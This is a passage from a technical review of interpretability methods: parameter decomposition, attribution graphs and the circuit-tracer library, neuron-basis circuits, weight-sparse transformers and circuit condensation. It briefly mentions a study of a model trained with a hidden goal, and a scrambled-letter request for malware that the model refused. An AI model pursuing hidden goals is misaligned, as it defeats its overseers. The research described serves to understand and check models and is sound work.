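Another toy model computes $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per input. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 pieces that are active together, so they are in effect one large mechanism. APD had split this second matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen, but they were originally unsure how the matrix should be split. When they set the importance penalty too high, SPD also produced roughly one piece per input, but it then reproduced the model's output poorly. When the neurons were spread over two or three layers, SPD found mechanisms that crossed layers, but the results were sensitive to the random seed.

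### A four-layer language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a whole language model. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds two losses.

The first is for adversarial ablation. Random scaling rarely produces the most damaging combination of pieces. When training used random scaling alone, an optimiser could find settings for the supposedly unimportant pieces that made the output worse than random. VPD searches for such settings during training and penalises the damage they do.

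The second discourages pieces that combine two unrelated mechanisms. If $s_c$ is the total importance of piece $c$ over $N$ token positions, the penalty is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

A piece that is fully important at 500 of 1,000 positions has a penalty of 4.48. Splitting it into two pieces that are each important at 250 positions lowers the combined penalty to 3.99. The ordinary importance penalty would be the same in both cases.

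VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000, with an average of 205 important at any one position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of pieces. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
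| All pieces, intact | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that the decomposition misses a lot, even though the losses look close. With only the pieces that VPD marks as important, the model performs about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. The decomposition also has limited resistance to adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 25 after 160.

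The number of pieces VPD used hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which replace MLP blocks with sparse features, used more features when more were available. This suggests that VPD doesn't keep dividing mechanisms just because more pieces are available.

The attention components usually spanned several heads. In the second layer, one query component and one key component, both active at nearly every position, interacted to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing this interaction weakened attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly, not only in the one that looked like a previous-token head. A circuit made of whole heads would have split this mechanism across several nodes.

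### Circuits and an edit

To build a circuit for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues learn new importance values that need to preserve only that prediction, then use gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining piece affects the others. For example, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586, and the circuit for this prediction has 150 pieces. The strongest path carries information about the princess's gender to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing one output piece on this path changes the top prediction to "his". Another path responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

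When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search without random or adversarial ablation, they found a circuit of only six pieces. It gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. Under adversarial ablation the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. They conclude that the small circuit is sufficient for the prediction but misleading about how the model makes it. They suspect that much of the earlier work on learned masks has the same problem.

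The adversarial result alone doesn't prove this, since the adversary may combine pieces in ways that never occur when the model runs normally. A second example is more direct evidence. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the full model lowers this probability to 0.015. In the circuit, where all other pieces are deleted, the same removal leaves it at about 1. The standard sufficiency test would therefore have missed a part the model depends on.

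Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would predict "o", as in the surprised face ":o". LoRA adapters trained on 10 examples for the same purpose disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but did more damage elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project, trained the same language model through selected pieces and reports better performance after switching to a single piece whose label mentioned only German.

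### Larger models

In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". However, no one appears to have published a decomposition of a whole language model larger than the one they decomposed, and the evidence from single matrices is mixed.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They compared VPD with their own method, ASPD. In one test, a language model had to pick out which of five examples didn't belong to a given component. On Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's components and 20% of the time with VPD's, the same as guessing. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because VPD needs careful adjustment for each new model.

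ASPD learns features of the residual stream and uses each one to switch a single piece of a weight matrix on or off. It trains the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, it found pieces that match several steps of the indirect-object circuit, including duplicate-token detection in head 3.0 and induction in head 5.5, which both feed an S-inhibition piece in head 8.6.

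But ASPD no longer requires the pieces to sum to the original weights or to withstand ablation in any combination. Its developers found that the losses enforcing these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without those losses, the pieces can reproduce a matrix's outputs on familiar text even if they don't decompose its weights, and little would rule out the cheat in the three-input example.

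### Tuning, computation and recognisable mechanisms

SPD removed the need to choose $k$, but VPD still has six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The coefficient on the importance penalty is among the most sensitive. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly. Too many pieces are active at once if it is too low.

The method also takes a lot of compute. VPD predicts importance with a separate eight-layer transformer, which, judging by its published dimensions, has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model, and each step included an adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model on a narrower set of texts might take less compute.

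Even with unlimited computation, the shortest description might not consist of mechanisms a person would recognise. One piece on the "princess" path responds to female names and words about women, but also to other contexts, perhaps scientific ones. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. They developed a way to group pieces that are important at the same positions, but did not tune it carefully and rarely used it.

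It is also unclear how much adversarial robustness to demand of a decomposition. In superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little interference that mostly cancels out. Among the inactive mechanisms, an adversary can keep only those whose interference pushes the output in the same direction, which changes the output even if the decomposition is correct. Demanding complete robustness would therefore rule out some good decompositions.

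Redundancy is another problem. If either of two mechanisms can do a task alone, the importance penalty favours marking only one as important, because keeping that one intact preserves the output no matter how much of the other is ablated. The resulting description would be short and would survive adversarial ablation, but it would leave out the second mechanism.

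## Attribution graphs and the circuit-tracer library

An attribution graph deals with superposition by splitting a model's activations into features, rather than splitting its weights as parameter decomposition does. Each graph covers a single prompt and shows which features led to the model's next token and how they affected one another. The method described here comes from two papers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published together in March 2025.

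### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network on the activations of the model they are studying. Given an activation vector $h$, the network computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature writes. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. There are many more features than entries in $h$, often 32 times as many, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one input, so the network represents each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and check which output tokens it makes more or less likely.

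The main types of network differ in what $\tilde{h}$ has to match.

| Type | Input | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP block | The output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The output of each MLP block, using features from that layer and all earlier ones |

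Sparse autoencoders show what a model represents at one point, but not how it computes the next representation. If an MLP block lies between two of their features, researchers can only estimate how much one affects the other, because the block is nonlinear. A transcoder replaces the MLP block, so transcoder features connect to one another directly.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have the activations $a^\ell$, and the prediction for that layer's MLP output is $\hat{y}^\ell$:

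$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs because one feature can write to many layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the original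 model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.

Training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100 for two million features in Gemma-2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and about 3,844 hours for five million features in the 9B version.

### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Replacing a model's MLP blocks with its transcoder gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention heads.

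In the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. Small errors in one layer still change the input to the next and accumulate. The transcoder for Haiku reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately, with a normalised error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

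To study one prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections, which turn the replacement into a *local* replacement model:

- They add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at each layer and token. These differences are the error nodes. They affect later nodes but have no incoming edges, and no one can interpret them.
- They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation at the values from the original model's run.

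The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

### Calculating and pruning the graph

Freezing makes the effects between features linear. With its attention pattern fixed, a head computes a weighted sum, and normalisation divides by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

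$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $W_{\text{dec},s}$ is what $s$ writes at each layer, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction $t$ reads. $J$ sums over every path from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose $s$ is in layer 6 with an activation of 2, and $t$ is in layer 8 at the same token. The vectors $s$ writes in layers 6 and 7 match the direction $t$ reads by 0.5 and 0.3, so the edge through the residual stream has a weight of 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. If $t$ were at a later token, the signal would have to pass through an attention head. With an attention weight of 0.4 and a match of 1.5 after the head's output-value product, the edge would be 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The edges entering a feature add up to its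 value before the threshold. If $t$ receives 1.6 from $s$, 0.9 from another feature and −0.4 from an error node, its value before the threshold is 2.1.

One backward pass from $t$ gives the weights of all its incoming edges. These weights are exact for the local replacement model, but not necessarily for the original model, and computing them requires no corrupt prompt. Edge attribution patching also uses a gradient, but only to approximate the effect of swapping in a corrupt value.

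Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an output token receives 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. The rescaled edges are 0.75 and 0.25. If X receives equal amounts from P and Q, and Y receives all of its input from P, then P's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and Q's is 0.375. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

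The result may still have hundreds of nodes, so a person groups related ones into supernodes. Which nodes count as related depends on the prompt. When the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

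### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains a longer route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut that operates alongside it. On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote a group of features that makes the model say "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the same answer.

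Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

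They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that were not US states, they had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

The changes in output are the best evidence here, because agreement between groups of features can be partly automatic. The experiments hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so a feature's direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so their results are better evidence that an effect exists than of its typical size.

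In another case, Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always choose its rhyme early.

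These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their case studies also include a model trained to have a hidden goal.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap in attribution graphs is attention. A graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended to a particular token, because the attention patterns are held fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph for the next word has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter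 B in the list of options but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A graph with frozen attention would also leave out the step that selects the right name in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-mover heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens, though the number of pairs grows quadratically. Later work has extended the graphs with sparse autoencoders for attention outputs or the residual stream.

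Error nodes can hide the rest of the computation. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know what kept those features inactive. The graph omits inactive features, so researchers have to find them separately, for instance by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

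Features may also be too specific to match the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none because different features covered different contexts. Larger transcoders tend to make this problem worse. This specificity also makes graphs hard to combine, since two prompts may use different features for what looks like the same step.

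Finally, the local replacement model may respond to changes differently from the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72). The same change made in both models had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. A graph therefore provides hypotheses to test, and those about long chains are the least reliable.

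### Using circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced a public version of the method for open-weight models. Participants in its fellowship programme led the project, in collaboration with the research group Decode Research. The library is circuit-tracer, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. It doesn't train transcoders, but a user who already has them can do the rest of the work in one place:

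1. Load a model and its transcoders by name.
2. Find the graph by supplying a prompt. By default, the library works back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already have 95% of the probability.
3. View the graph in a browser after choosing how much influence to keep. Clicking on a feature brings up its strongest connections and the texts that activate it most.
4. Annotate the useful features and group them into supernodes. The page's web address stores the annotations, so a program can read them later.
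5. Intervene by giving a feature's layer, token position, number and new value. The library returns the new output and the new feature activations, and it can also keep an intervention in place while the model writes a longer text.

Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 0.44. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original activation, "Sacramento" became the top answer with a probability of 0.30, and "Austin" fell to 0.09. The result suggests that Gemma also represents the state as a separate step. But changes this strong probably lie far outside the model's normal range, so the result is weak evidence of how much Gemma usually relies on those features.

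As of November 2025, transcoders for individual layers were available for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the dense Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders were available only for Gemma-2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The library runs on a single GPU, and Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Gemma-2 2B also runs on the free version of Google Colab.

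Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, requires no coding or special hardware. Users can generate graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, run interventions, and save and share the results. The site also provides feature descriptions written by a language model.

Each graph still explains only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues note that no one yet knows how to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task, and that even with such a method, labelling and grouping features by hand would be a bottleneck.

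### Automatic annotation

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) instead uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or corrects groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

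Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs. They gave a language model a description of each group and asked it to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and then the five texts out of ten that activated at least one feature in the group.

| Grouping | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
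| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's lead on the first test may not mean much, because it groups features by their descriptions and the test measures whether those descriptions fit together. People also group features by their role in the graph, which a description may not mention. On the second test, which uses the texts themselves, GPT-5 mini and people score about the same.

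The researchers then wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The program found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. It missed the features in two others, and the last had none to find. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's likely answers, so it could easily guess that Texas is the missing step. The interventions are more convincing, because setting these groups to zero made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts the model had originally got wrong.

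Searching for unexpected mechanisms is harder. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model select ten for review, and found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". On arithmetic prompts, the program's groups were too coarse to recover the known mechanism. The program ignores each feature's layer, its token position and all the edges in the graph, so it could still use much more information.

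### Whether learned features are necessary

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and don't reproduce the MLP's output exactly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that one could apply the rest of their method to ordinary MLP neurons. They prefer learned features because both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on all their measures, including interpretability.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Some used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used individual neurons, but first set those with low activations to zero. In Arora and colleagues' tests on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using individual neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated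 gradients with RelP, the relevance method of Jafari and colleagues, closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the behaviour almost fully, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

They also traced the Dallas prompt in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like those in Haiku, and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar prompts, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

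This makes a good case for including neurons in any comparison of methods, but a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The "Dallas" group has one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The researchers left out more than 90% of the neurons their search found, and they agree that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

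In an October 2026 essay reported by the Hindustan Times, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argues that networks seem opaque largely because researchers have had poor tools and too little imagination. One neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which looks like superposition. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

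If the sample is representative, about 92,000 neurons in that model still have no single main meaning. A broad enough label can also make almost any mixture look like one concept, so labels should be judged mainly by whether they predict when a neuron will stay inactive, as they do for the dobermann and the snail.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with one for socks, and researchers couldn't tell this from either label. The objection applies equally to learned features. Even if every node had a correct label, researchers would still have to work out what the nodes do in combination, which attribution graphs so far show only partly and for one prompt at a time.

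## Training a model so that its circuits become small

The methods described so far take the model's weights as given. If training has spread a function over hundreds of connections, even a perfect search will return hundreds of connections. Some researchers instead change the model so that the function depends on fewer connections. Any circuit they find belongs to the changed model, so they need further evidence to connect it to the model people use.

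### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. This should reduce superposition, because a neuron with few connections is less able to share a concept with many others. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training progressed, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough to displace another.

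The models learned to predict Python code. The OpenAI team then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 0.86. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron or one channel of an attention head or the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. They set every node outside the circuit to its average value on ordinary training text.

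The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to explain in full:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the position where the string should end attends to the opening mark.
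3. The head uses the second signal as its value and copies it to that position, where it favours the matching closing mark.

On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit from the full sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which still took about a day each. They released the models and circuits, and Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* page lets users browse one model's neurons.

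The explanation of one circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes. To close a list, the model must output "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs "]]" if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a context of 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the circuit can tell a nested list from a flat one. In a context of 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit should close the nested list with "]". The full model makes this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment causes the opposite mistake, where the model closes a flat list with "]]".

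Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are designed for dense matrices. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect these models will never match the most capable dense ones.

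### What pruning can get wrong

The pruned circuit may be misleading even for the sparse model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports how a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, with a clear difference on two of three tasks. But the pruning method could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" a sentence about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

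A further test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next pronoun should match the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The unpruned model got 81% of prompts right when both names had the same gender, which rules out this shortcut as its main method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these same-gender prompts.

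These experiments used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The replication's author concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. The results therefore count against the pruning step, particularly with zero ablation, and not against sparse training. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition recommends the random or adversarial ablation used in that method.

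*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides further evidence for sparse training. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, so studying the sparse model revealed a weakness in models that hadn't been retrained. The shared failure doesn't prove that the same circuit causes it in both kinds of model.

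To link a sparse model more closely to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model with "bridges" between the two. At each layer, one part of the bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training encourages the output to stay close to the dense model's when a run starts in either model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

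The researchers then took a prompt with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote signal to its value for a single-quoted string, and converted this change into one for the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridge can find a direction that matters to the dense model, but not that the dense model computes it in the same steps as the sparse model. Both models also had only four layers.

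### Condensing one behaviour in an existing model

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and concentrates one behaviour in fewer connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks. The original weights stay frozen, and all changes go into a LoRA adapter. Each round works as follows:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method for scoring edges.
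2. Close the lowest-scoring 30%, so that they carry values from a corrupt prompt.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps to reproduce the original model's output, rather than the correct answers, through the edges that remain. Senthil Kumar calls this healing.
4. Test the circuit and the full adapted model on separate prompts. Accept the round if the accuracy of both has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the full model's perplexity on a mixed set of texts has risen by no more than 5%.
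5. Otherwise backtrack to the last accepted state and halve the size of the cut, down to a minimum of 5%.

Backtracking is useful because performance often stays level for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut.

The experiment covered four behaviours in eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B, with three random seeds. The condensed circuits were smaller than the ones EAP-IG found in the original model in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. The table shows how many times larger the alternatives were on average.

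| Behaviour | EAP-IG on the original model | Same loop, frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Repeated sequences | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| Python documentation strings | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| All | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The last column is a control in which the loop runs with the weights frozen. It is needed because the loop ranks the edges again after every cut, which might have made it a better search method even without the adapter. With frozen weights, the loop's circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 combinations, and on average only slightly smaller than EAP-IG's. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from changing the weights. This makes it unlikely that the small circuits were already in the original model and earlier searches missed them, although a greedy search can't rule that out.

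Testing every subset of a circuit's edges is possible only when the circuit is small. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits with at most 13 edges and found that 11 had no smaller subset that could do the task. Of the other eight, the worst had 12 edges when three were enough. The edge count leaves out what happens inside the heads, MLP blocks and adapter, so even a three-edge circuit may involve a lot of computation. The count also depends on the kind of ablation, and at least two condensed circuits for documentation strings had an accuracy of zero under mean ablation.

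### How close the condensed circuit is to the original model

Across all runs, the condensed circuit typically chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for a frozen circuit of equal accuracy. Training the adapter directly reduces this divergence, so the difference is less impressive than it looks.

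There is better evidence that the location is right. The circuit EAP-IG selects in the original model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, whereas it would contain 8% of a random set. Senthil Kumar also used the circuits to predict which prompts the original model would get wrong. The score is the probability that a circuit is less confident on a random error than on a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for frozen circuits with the same number of edges. However, full-sized frozen circuits scored 0.981, so they may be the better choice for someone who only wants to predict errors.

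Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for indirect objects by hand and identified 26 heads. The condensed circuit for the same task has 24 heads, 17 of them among those 26. A frozen circuit of equal accuracy has 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit is cleaner, but it leaves out the previous-token heads and three of the eight backup heads, which are part of the known mechanism.

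Senthil Kumar then changed the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which should make the model switch names if the published account is right. The name switched for 93% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the frozen circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit follows the published account more closely than GPT-2 does. The difference in size may explain some of this gap, but the gap also suggests that condensation strengthens one route at the expense of others the original model uses. A condensed circuit is a good source of hypotheses about the original model, but the original may rely less on a given mechanism than the condensed circuit does.

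The condensed model is also not an obvious replacement for the original. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Each run condenses only one behaviour, and the median run takes about three hours on one A100 graphics processor.

### Sparse adapters for fine-tuning

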